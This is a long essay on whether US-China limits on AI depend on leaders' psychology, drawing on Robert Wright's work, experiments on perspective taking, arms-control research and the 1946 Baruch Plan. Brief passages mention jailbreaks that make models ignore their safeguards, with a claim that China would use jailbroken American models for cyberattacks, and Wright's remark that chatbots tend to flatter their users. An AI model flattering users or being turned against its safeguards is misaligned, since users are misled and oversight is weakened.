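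Wright's remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else, without necessarily sharing their feelings or approving of them. He values it mainly because it makes other people's reactions easier to predict. For example, in 2026 Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, criticised Trump for not complaining in Beijing about China's treatment of its neighbours, which includes bumping Philippine boats. Wright answered that the Chinese would have laughed at the complaint, because the United States had just invaded Venezuela and was blockading Cuba.

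Wright also wants more contact between the two countries. Business people and scientists who work together and socialize at conferences learn what is happening in the other country's laboratories. He calls this "organic transparency" and sees it as a supplement to formal inspections, because AI will require much more detailed monitoring than nuclear weapons did.

Rozenshtein objected that the shared interest is already obvious. Even extreme China hawks would like to cooperate if they could, he argued, so the question is whether institutions can make cooperation possible. Wright replied that the mindset in Washington is itself the difficulty, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. Understanding the rival better can change leaders' decisions only if they already fear AI enough to be in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

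### Whose minds would have to change

Goldsmith asked whether Trump and Xi were the people who had to transform themselves. Wright, who has less to say about leaders themselves, answered that the change would have to reach society as a whole. Some politicians will always gain by making people afraid of other groups, and he thinks it may take a grassroots movement to resist them. He also wants to persuade the officials and analysts who shape China policy in Washington, and says he would make the same appeal to the Chinese.

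For this reason, Wright's argument only partly supports the psychological explanation, which concerns the beliefs of particular leaders. If politicians stoke fear of China because voters reward it, any president would face the same temptation. The voters' biases would still be psychological, but for the president they would be a fact of domestic politics.

Americans' views of China have softened a little. The psychologist Allison Abbe's monograph for the US Army War College, *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 27% of Americans viewed China favourably in 2026, up from 14% in 2023. The share who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. In 2026, most still viewed China unfavourably (71%) and saw it as a competitor (60%). These questions were about China in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what Americans think China wants from AI.

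Leaders may also misjudge what voters would accept. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president who expects voters to punish an agreement with China could therefore be wrong, although voters who favour international engagement in general may still dislike that agreement.

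### How each side explains the other's behaviour

In 2016, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, published in 2024. They described confrontations between the two countries in the South China Sea and around Hawaii and asked respondents about each side's motives. Respondents in both countries saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as aggressive, as attribution error would predict. The Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than the Americans judged Chinese ones.

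Abbe describes a similar study in which American adults said they preferred to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally assumed that Chinese citizens would rather escalate. Those who felt they had much in common with Chinese people were more likely to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and seeking dominance.

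The harsher Chinese judgements are surprising in light of other research that Abbe reviews. Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character, whereas East Asians consider a wider range of causes. East Asians also do better in some tests of seeing from another person's position. In one test, a partner who could see only some of the objects on a grid told students how to move them. The American students failed to take full account of the partner's view in 24% of trials, and 65% of them moved the wrong object or asked for clarification. Only one Chinese student did so, on a single trial. A similar experiment with British and Taiwanese adults found much the same biases in both groups, so the cultural difference may depend on the task. Working out what a partner can see doesn't seem to make people more charitable about a rival's motives.

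In the AI race, the most important American belief about Chinese motives is that China would use superintelligence to impose its system of government on other countries. Wright attributes this fear to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and to much of Washington. He suspects that Americans are projecting onto China their own habit of remaking other governments. Some scholars of China, including David Kang and colleagues in a 2025 article that Abbe cites, also dispute that China seeks global dominance.

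Wright supports his view by imagining a Martian who has to decide which country should not dominate AI. The Martian might notice, he says, that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so under nearly every president. China's record is less peaceful than this suggests, since its navy killed dozens of Vietnamese in a fight over a reef in 1988. A state's restraint while it was weaker is also limited evidence of how it would behave with a decisive advantage. Wright's complaint that people in Washington seldom debate the assumption is more convincing.

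Chinese suspicions of the United States pose a different problem because they are partly correct. Wright notes that Americans describe their controls on chip exports as defensive, while many Chinese believe the controls are meant to keep China down. But in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A Chinese leader who understood the controls exactly as their designers did would still see a policy of keeping China behind. Seeing a rival accurately can reveal real hostility or conflicting interests, as Jervis thought it would have done with Japan in the 1930s, and a leader may then think worse of the rival.

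In experiments in the United States and China described in *The Damocles Delusion*, people who felt their own state was more powerful perceived greater threats. The proposed reason is that feeling powerful leads people to rely on gut feelings and prior beliefs. In some models of an AI race, a comfortable lead gives a country reason to pause, but if leaders react as these participants did, the same lead could make an American president more afraid of China.

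### Offers and signals

Attribution error makes bargaining harder too. In reactive devaluation, people rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), the psychologist Lee Ross treats this as a barrier to settling disputes. In the best-known experiment, researchers showed Americans a 1986 Soviet disarmament proposal and attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, President Ronald Reagan or neutral analysts. People rated the same terms lower when they believed that Gorbachev had proposed them.

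Some of this discount is reasonable. An adversary seldom proposes terms that would hurt it, so someone with no time to study a disarmament plan can learn something from knowing who wrote it. Governments have experts who can read the terms, but discussion among them may not remove the bias. In three large group experiments published in 2022, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and two colleagues tested reactive devaluation and other biases that favour hawkish choices, and found that groups were as biased as individuals. Putting one member in charge made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones.

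Who proposes an AI agreement may therefore affect whether it is accepted. Washington might judge a text more fairly if scientists from both countries drafted it, or if a third government proposed it, than if the same text came from Beijing.

A government can also try to win trust through its actions. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take, so taking it is evidence of a state's intentions. For example, inviting American inspectors into its largest data centre would be much riskier for China if it were hiding a forbidden training run there. In the simplest theory, every observer should draw the same conclusion from such an act.

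*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who most needed reassurance about Iran were the least likely to change their minds, while those already inclined to believe in its good intentions became more confident, so the same signal drove hawks and doves further apart.

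Politicians differ in similar ways. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave members of Israel's parliament a survey experiment on costly signals. The signals worked overall, but how credible legislators found them depended on their foreign policy outlook, not on their military or political experience. Advisers may not correct for this. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm, than individuals did and revised it less when given new information. Both studies were about resolve, and people may process reassurance differently.

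These findings are among the better evidence for the psychological explanation. Historians can't put two presidents in the same situation, but experimenters can show a hawk and a dove the same signal and see them draw different conclusions. Similarly, a Chinese concession could improve one president's opinion of China enough to make restraint worthwhile but leave another's unchanged. Most participants in such research are students or ordinary citizens, though this may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had overstated how much the two groups differ.

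### Does it help to take the rival's perspective?

Wright's remedy can work only if people who try to see the rival's point of view get it roughly right and become more willing to cooperate as a result. Experimenters have found problems with both conditions.

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested how well people understand what others are afraid of. Half of her 839 American participants rated nine kinds of harm to explain why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them. The other half tried to guess the ratings of people who were worried about the issue. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of real answers, and compared the results with 500 sets of random responses. Participants who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Those who didn't were accurate less often than chance, but their wrong guesses were closer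 to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the fear. Sharing a party or an ideology mattered less than sharing the fear. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help.

Her participants had no quarrel with the people whose fears they were guessing and no reason to suspect deception, whereas leaders of rival states have both. If the result carries over to AI, a president who thinks the technology is fairly safe will struggle to understand a Chinese leader who fears it, however hard he tries, and may take a sincere proposal for limits as a trick. A leader's estimate of the rival would then depend partly on his own estimate of the danger, though the race models treat the two as separate.

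Nor does taking the other side's perspective always make people more cooperative. Abbe reviews several experiments with sharply different results.

| Participants | Task | Effect of perspective taking |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians | Several rounds of a simulated arms race against an "enemy" | Pairs in which both sides took the other's perspective had larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes |
| Students in Zhejiang, China | Deciding how much money to send to a partner | They sent more when the situation was cooperative and less when it was competitive |
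| East Asians and North Americans | Negotiating in mixed pairs | Perspective takers won more for themselves but created no more value for the pair |
| American and Chinese members of the public | Responding to a rival's attempt to calm a confrontation | Americans became more willing to respond in kind; Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate |

The last row comes from the experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. The Chinese respondents tended to see de-escalation as a sign of weakness, and thinking about the American point of view strengthened their existing suspicions. The researchers concluded that scholars had overstated how much empathy calms such rivalries. Abbe adds that American views of China have worsened since the researchers collected their data in 2016, so Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did, though nobody has repeated the experiment to find out.

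The simulated arms race is more encouraging for Wright and supports his claim that cognitive empathy differs from feeling someone's pain. Emotional empathy was associated with losses for the individual and, when both sides felt it, with fewer peaceful outcomes. But understanding a rival's perspective can also help people exploit the rival. In *But China!*, another podcast interview with Wright, Kuo raises the possibility of using it to deceive, and in one experiment Abbe cites, perspective taking made competitors more willing to lie.

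*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Don Casler and Dylan Groves, reports the experiment most relevant to agreements. They prompted some Americans to take the perspective of the leader of China or India, then asked whether the United States should accept treaty limits on its carbon emissions or its tactical nuclear weapons. According to Landau-Wells, the prompt increased cooperation only among people with particular party loyalties.

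Abbe advises officials to look for information about how their Chinese counterparts think, rather than rely on imagination, and to test and revise their assumptions against it. This fits Wright's case for more contact between the two countries better than his case for mindfulness meditation, which he believes can weaken tribal feeling. Meditation might make an American official less self-righteous, but he would still need evidence of what Xi thinks.

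### Meeting in person

Leaders can look for that information themselves by meeting. Marcus Holmes, one of Kertzer's co-authors, argues that people who talk face to face simulate each other's inner states with little effort, which helps them read intentions. According to Landau-Wells, Holmes believes this works even between people from different cultures. If he is right, a summit gives a leader evidence about the rival that no intelligence report can supply, and because that evidence is personal, it matters who the leader is.

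Leaders have also badly misjudged their counterparts in such meetings. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. German troops occupied Prague six months later. George W. Bush said in 2001 that he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and found him trustworthy. These cases suggest that a strong impression of sincerity is weak evidence of it, especially because a leader with hostile aims has the most to gain from making a good impression. However, two famous errors don't show how often leaders judge correctly, and admirers of summits can point to Reagan and Gorbachev.

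Familiarity may even make people overconfident. In one experiment that Abbe cites, Americans were more likely to assume that the person they were working with shared their point of view if that person was a friend or romantic partner than if that person was a stranger. Presidents who grow to like a foreign leader might make the same mistake.

Even if Trump read Xi perfectly, he would learn only what Xi intended at the time, not what AI a laboratory in Hangzhou might build in secret or what Xi's successor would want. A good meeting is therefore more useful for starting talks or agreeing on a crisis channel than for agreeing on a limit on AI that has to last for years.

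### A treaty without empathy

Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst and China hawk, came round to the idea of a treaty in the summer of 2026, though his opinion of China had not improved. *The coming US-China rapprochement*, an issue of Wright's NonZero newsletter, sets out his reasoning. The Trump administration had kept two powerful models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6, off the market while it assessed their risks. Harris objected to how Trump had used this power but thought some caution was right. Nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safeguards, and he was certain that China would jailbreak the most capable American models and use them for cyberattacks.

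But if the government held back every dangerous model, American progress would slow while China's continued. Harris concluded that the United States could safely be cautious only if it also restrained China. It could do so through a verifiable, enforceable treaty, or through what he called "sub-threshold warfare", which would disrupt Chinese AI development without starting an open war. He thought verification would be very hard but still wanted a treaty to be an option.

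Harris's argument is a problem for Wright because it reaches the same conclusion without cognitive empathy. Harris doesn't ask how the race looks from Beijing. He assumes the worst about what China would do with American models, and he wants verification because he doesn't trust the other side. Beliefs still matter, because Harris's view of the technology's dangers drove his argument. His case shows that a higher estimate of the danger can change a policy even when the opinion of the rival stays low. The same fear could also lead a government to choose sabotage, which Harris presents as the alternative to a treaty.

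Some empathy might still be useful in the negotiations. A treaty also has to satisfy the Chinese government, and American negotiators who can't tell what Beijing fears will waste time on terms it would never accept. This role for empathy is modest, and professional diplomats with good intelligence could fill it without any change in the public's outlook.

Wright welcomes Harris's conversion and hopes more hawks will follow. He accepts that deeply hostile states can make deals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but he doesn't believe a few narrow deals between adversaries will be enough. He expects that as AI advances, the two countries will need to coordinate their policies in increasing detail. He thinks they can manage this only if they are also deeply engaged with each other economically, culturally and scientifically. He would like each to stop thinking of the other as an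 adversary, though they could remain competitors.

His reply is more convincing for strict limits on AI than for talks, crisis channels or shared rules about terrorists, which require little of either side. A strict limit would need constant revision as methods improve, and governments that distrust each other would find it difficult to agree on every revision.

Organic transparency could reduce the need for inspections, but it involves the same trade-off between transparency and security. A scientist who reassures a foreign colleague over drinks may also give away an algorithm, so security officials on both sides would want to stop the conversation. States can also use ordinary commerce for espionage. Wright tells the story of an aircraft that China ordered from Boeing for its leader, which according to widespread reports arrived full of American listening devices. He thinks the story is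 probably true and uses it to show that Americans rarely hear what the Chinese hold against them.

### Whether minds can change in time

Goldsmith finds Wright's programme too slow. He told Wright that international agreements on difficult technologies take decades, and that the treaty against biological weapons failed even though it dealt with one of the easier problems. The Western allies cooperated during the Cold War partly because the United States paid for their defence, and nothing similar binds China. Nationalism is growing in many countries, and people's evolved biases won't disappear on a schedule. He said reading the book had made him more pessimistic.

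Wright doesn't claim to be optimistic, but he hopes that a near miss or a small disaster will frighten people into cooperating. He thinks AI may frighten them more effectively than climate change has, because humans evolved to respond to threats that seem alive. He also points out that within a few months in 2026, Anthropic's disclosure of its Mythos model's hacking abilities led Washington to start vetting new models and talking to China about their misuse. Mythos had not caused a catastrophe. Officials seem to have responded to new information about a danger, without first changing how they felt about China.

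A reviewer of the book in The New Republic doubts that a common threat unites people, writing that nuclear war has threatened everyone for more than 80 years without making humanity wiser or more cooperative. This overstates the case, because Washington and Moscow signed several agreements limiting nuclear weapons and tests. But those agreements came slowly and left both countries with enough warheads to destroy each other, so the comparison is still a reason to doubt that fear of AI will produce strict limits quickly.

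In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, the blogger Peter McCluskey asks whether the leaders of America's opposing political movements could become more compassionate in time to avert a catastrophe. He writes that in normal times he would say no, but he sees two reasons for some hope. An outside threat often ends quarrels between groups, and AI might be such a threat. AI companies have also had good reasons so far to train their models to talk in ways that reduce polarisation, and people who no longer trust newspapers or politicians may come to trust a chatbot that takes no side.

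The first of these hopes is weaker for AI than for an invasion. An invader is plainly outside both groups, but many Americans see the danger as AI in Chinese hands, and that fear deepens the quarrel. Wright is also less confident than McCluskey about chatbots. He told Goldsmith that models tend to flatter their users, and that countries that don't want American companies to dominate them are starting to train AI on their own national histories. An AI could explain to American and Chinese users why the other's government feels threatened, but companies will build it to do that only if their customers want to hear it.

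## What comparisons across many leaders and agreements show

Experiments can show that a hawk and a dove interpret the same signal differently, but not whether that difference has ever changed a treaty. Researchers look for evidence about real governments by comparing many leaders or agreements. The main difficulty is that leaders don't take office at random. American voters, for instance, are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom than in a recession, so a simple comparison of growth under different presidents would partly measure how growth affects who holds office.

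### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this difficulty by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, such as a heart attack or a plane crash. The timing of these deaths has nothing to do with the state of the economy. They left out assassinations because political turmoil could cause both the killing and a change in growth.

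Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and 57 of the deaths had usable growth figures. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, then tested whether the change was unusually large for that country. The changes around deaths varied 31% more than they normally would. They estimated from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six) adds at least 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Average growth neither rose nor fell after a death, as we would expect if some successors are better than their predecessors and others worse.

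Two checks support the design. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier. Growth in the year before a leader's death also did not predict the death. Their method comes close to Jervis's test because it compares each leader with the person who actually took over.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate across 29 leaders' deaths was 2.1 points a year. The 22 deaths in democracies produced no detectable change. Jones and Olken attribute the difference to parliaments, parties and other institutions that limit what a democratic leader can do. Among autocrats, they found a strong effect in the nine cases without political parties and none in the 15 cases with them. These groups are tiny, so they are weak evidence that the effect is small in China, where a party rules. China is also one of their most dramatic examples,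 with growth averaging 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death.

The absence of an effect in democracies is also ambiguous. If a party replaces a dead prime minister with a close colleague, policy may continue unchanged even though a different kind of leader would have altered it. And we can infer little about any one leader from a general finding about leaders. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

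Economic growth is a poor substitute for arms control because every country has a growth rate every year and one government can ruin it alone, while agreements are rare and need the consent of two governments. The closest outcome to arms control that Jones and Olken examined was armed conflict, which they scored from 0 for none to 3 for a major war. They found no unusual change in conflict after leaders' deaths, but they warn that conflicts may be too rare for their method to detect one. Their list of deaths includes no Soviet leader, although four died in office after 1945, three of them within two and a half years of one another.

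Research on nuclear proliferation is closer to the subject. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz reported that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. They argued that former rebels place a high value on national independence. The finding supports the psychological explanation, because a leader's past cannot be a reaction to the situation in office. But countries where rebels come to power differ from other countries, often in ways that would make nuclear weapons attractive to any leader. Also, unlike an agreement, a decision to seek nuclear weapons does not require a rival's consent.

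### Uncertainty as an opening

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) concludes that adversaries are more likely to sign arms control agreements when political change makes them less sure about each other. She also examines why some agreements include inspectors while others rely on each side to report on itself. She and Coe had earlier studied why arms control is rare.

Vaynman starts from domestic political volatility, a significant change in a country's politics that might also change its foreign policy. A new leader or a wave of strikes gives foreign governments reason to doubt what they thought they knew about the country. In Vaynman's sense, uncertainty is greatest when a government sees a 50% chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat. At 10% or 90%, the government is fairly sure what to expect.

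She then describes two paths to an agreement. On the hedging path, two states expect each other to behave, so they rely on informal understandings and avoid the burden of monitoring. When politics in one of them becomes volatile, the other wants some protection and asks for a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. On the risking path, each state expects the other to cheat, so they have no agreement. Volatility creates a possibility that the rival has changed, which makes a deal worth trying, but only with monitoring intensive enough to catch cheating if it hasn't.

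An example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how one kind of change can lead to such different agreements. Suppose an informal understanding is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies and −8 if the rival cheats. With light monitoring, these values become 3.5 and −4. With intensive monitoring, they become 2 and −1, because inspectors cost money and see secrets but catch cheating early. Having no agreement is worth 0.

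| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.75 | 1.7 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −3.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −6.8 | −3.25 | −0.7 | No agreement |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that a rival will cheat from 10% to 30% is hedging, and one that lowers its estimate from 90% to 60% is taking a risk. Neither has changed its mind about whether the other side is a friend or an enemy. At 60%, the government still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it signs anyway. Washington and Moscow both had such doubts in 1987 when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped.

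Vaynman's evidence comes from a new dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. By that count, arms control is only slightly more common than war between states. The definition is broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany, and agreements between states on fairly good terms. In the statistical analysis, Vaynman compares pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not. Her measures of volatility include changes of leader and cabinet, as well as demonstrations, riots and general strikes.

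An earlier version of the analysis, in a doctoral dissertation with the same title, covered 1816 to 2007. Vaynman (2014) controlled for other influences and found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as her theory predicts. Agreements are so rare, however, that even if a new leader in Washington or Beijing greatly increased the chance of one, it would still be unlikely in any given year.

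Vaynman's case studies include both paths outside the Cold War. India and Pakistan had enjoyed a modest thaw in the 1990s, and both had recently changed leaders when they signed the Lahore Declaration in 1999, which she treats as a hedge. But both had also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which would have given any pair of leaders a reason to reduce the risk of an accident. Egypt and Israel had fought a war in 1973. In 1977 Egypt had food riots and Israel elected a new government, and two years later the two countries signed a peace treaty with demilitarised zones.

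Vaynman's theory is a third position between the psychological and structural explanations. In the psychological explanation, a new leader matters because his beliefs differ from his predecessor's. In Vaynman's, a new leader can matter before anyone knows what he believes, because the rival has to recalculate. Another newcomer might have had the same effect, but the old leader would not. Riots can also make an agreement possible, even if the leader stays the same. Her theory still relies heavily on beliefs, but they are the rival's, and they shift when circumstances change.

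The statistics alone cannot distinguish Vaynman's explanation from competing ones. If agreements follow changes of leader, the reason may be the rival's uncertainty, or some new leaders may want agreements more than their predecessors did. Agreements that follow unrest are harder to explain by a leader's personality, but a government facing strikes may simply want to spend less on weapons. Clary, in *The politics of peace*, finds that economic crises give leaders an incentive to conciliate rivals, provided that nobody else in the government can veto it. That explanation does not require the rival to be uncertain. The pattern in monitoring supports Vaynman's explanation only a little, since states that distrust each other would demand more inspections under almost any theory.

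It is also somewhat unclear what "uncertainty" adds on the risking path. A government that moves from 90% to 60% has become less certain but also more hopeful, and in the worked example a further fall to 30% would make an agreement even more attractive. The prediction for the hedging path is more distinctive, because a *less* favourable view of the other side leads to a formal agreement.

The United States and China would approach limits on AI with little trust in each other. A change of leader might persuade one side to take a risk, but only with intensive monitoring, which neither side can yet safely accept.

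### The hawk's advantage

A leader who wants an agreement also needs support at home. The saying that only Nixon could go to China reflects a common view that hawks win this support more easily because nobody suspects them of being soft on an enemy. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this view with a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawks were better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation.

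In later work, *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue that hawks who make friendly gestures can be at a disadvantage abroad, which might offset their advantage at home. The reputation that reassures American voters could make a Chinese leader suspect a trick. A hawkish president might therefore be able to win domestic approval for an agreement but have more trouble negotiating one with China.

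In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), model why senators may trust a hawk's treaty more. Each politician values two things: the resources left over for civilian use, and the country's share of international influence. If the country spends a share m of its resources on the military and its rival spends n, a politician's payoff is

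(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n).

The number g is the weight a politician gives to influence, so a hawk has a high g. Suppose both countries spend 20%. A politician with g = 0.8 would not cut spending alone, but would cut it to 15% if the rival cut to 5%. A politician with g = 0.45 would cut to 10% even if the rival cut nothing.

A dovish president therefore has a credibility problem. Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply. They can infer that a deal is safe when the president who signed it would make cuts only if the rival did. They can infer much less from a dove's signature, since a dove might have signed even if the deal were unsafe.

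A dovish president can solve the problem by winning over a senator who is an expert on defence and more hawkish than most colleagues. In return, that senator can demand a concession, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, which Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Even if other senators know the president won the endorsement this way, the size of the concession can help them judge whether the treaty is safe, because the expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe deal than a safe one.

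Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia after 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved them all, though two waited more than a decade. Democratic presidents signed six, and the Senate approved four. Of the other two, Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II, which limited nuclear forces, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The difference in success rates is not statistically significant, since two failures distributed at random among the 15 treaties would both be treaties signed by Democrats about one time in seven.

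Most of their evidence therefore comes from comparing two pairs of treaties. Nixon's first agreements on strategic weapons passed easily in 1972, and his administration already wanted the new submarines and bombers he promised the military. In 1979, Carter sought support for SALT II from Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat who wanted military spending to grow by 4 or 5% a year in real terms instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% in December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and no concession Carter could realistically have offered would have saved the treaty.

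The treaties in the other pair are more alike in content. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia without a vote against, although it had no verification system of its own. Barack Obama's New START set broadly similar limits on nuclear warheads, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, with only 32% of voting Republicans in favour. Before the vote, Obama had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise American nuclear weapons.

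That figure overstates what being a dove cost Obama. He accepted that some modernisation was necessary, and said only that the spending was more than he would have preferred. In both pairs, the Democrat was also the later president and faced worse relations with Moscow. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START contained a new inspection system that senators could dispute. Republican senators may also have wanted to deny a Democratic president a victory. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish this motive from sincere hawkishness.

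The comparison still supports a limited role for the leader. A dove and a hawk may be able to sign much the same treaty, but the dove's may come with a larger military build-up elsewhere. What a leader must concede to get a treaty also depends on who sits in the Senate. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control between 1963 and 2021 to find the combinations of conditions that led to each outcome. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

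### How leaders come to sign

In all the studies of agreements, circumstances help select the leaders, a problem that Jones and Olken avoided in their study of economic growth. For example, if an arms race strains the economy, a ruling party may choose a reformer who promises to end it, but the same strain might have pushed a more conventional successor to try to end it too.

Selection also affects the evidence on hawks. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the most hawkish presidents never sign a treaty, because they won't make even the smallest cuts the rival would accept. The Republicans in their list of treaties are therefore hawks who wanted an agreement, and their success doesn't show that hawks in general are good for arms control. Some doves may be missing from the list too, because a Democrat who expects the premium to be too high can give up on a treaty or use an executive agreement,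 which avoids the two-thirds vote. In either case, the list would not show the obstacle.

Even if enough leaders of rival powers had died in office to allow a statistical test, their deaths would make only the timing of the change random, not the choice of successor. When a Soviet general secretary died, the surviving members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, chose the next one knowing what condition the country was in.

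## The Baruch Plan of 1946: no agreement while one side led

The earliest of the six cases began in 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark the previous autumn, and the British had told him about the secret project to build one in the United States. He met Winston Churchill in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the project and to start negotiating joint control of atomic energy before the bomb was ready. In a memorandum quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He also thought early talks would help create the trust that control would require.

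In a secret note from that September, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Churchill and Roosevelt rejected an international agreement and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. But Bohr's ideas were also incomplete. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI governance, he did not say how control would work, who would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants, and even a more sympathetic president would have had to answer those questions.

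Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, came to support international control more slowly. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give Moscow no atomic information without a real concession, such as a more liberal Soviet government. By September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, he had dropped that condition. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he argued that secrecy would drive the Soviet Union into a desperate secret arms race. He cared less about whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to get the bomb than about whether they would be willing partners when they had it. He proposed that the Soviets not build a bomb while the West shared peaceful atomic technology and promised not to use its own bombs. Stimson was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that this made an idealistic policy less risky for him.

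### From Oppenheimer's plan to Baruch's

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which turned to consultants led by the public administrator David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The consultants' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, held that inspections alone would not be enough. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to keep working out what each plant was for. The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to own the mines and run every dangerous plant, so that anyone else caught operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

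The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be very hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised this idea, and it failed. The United States would hand over its plants in stages and its bombs at the end, and the report set no date for the country to stop making bombs.

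President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He left more of the mining to private companies, added swift punishment for violators and stopped the five great powers from using their UN Security Council veto to block a penalty. In his speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) also said that one of the authority's earliest tasks should be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium.

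Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned atomic bombs and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the arrangement with the veto intact. The draft did not provide for inspections. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure nobody else could arm.

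At the end of December, the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of steps. The order mattered so much because only the United States had any bombs to give up.

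| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey of raw materials, inspections, penalties in force | Ban on bombs, all stocks destroyed within three months |
| Later steps | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Committees work out control, subject to the veto |
| Danger for Washington | Small at first, since it keeps its bombs | It disarms without knowing whether the Soviet Union is building a bomb |
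| Danger for Moscow | It reveals its uranium and plants while the United States can still back out | Small, since it has no bombs to destroy |

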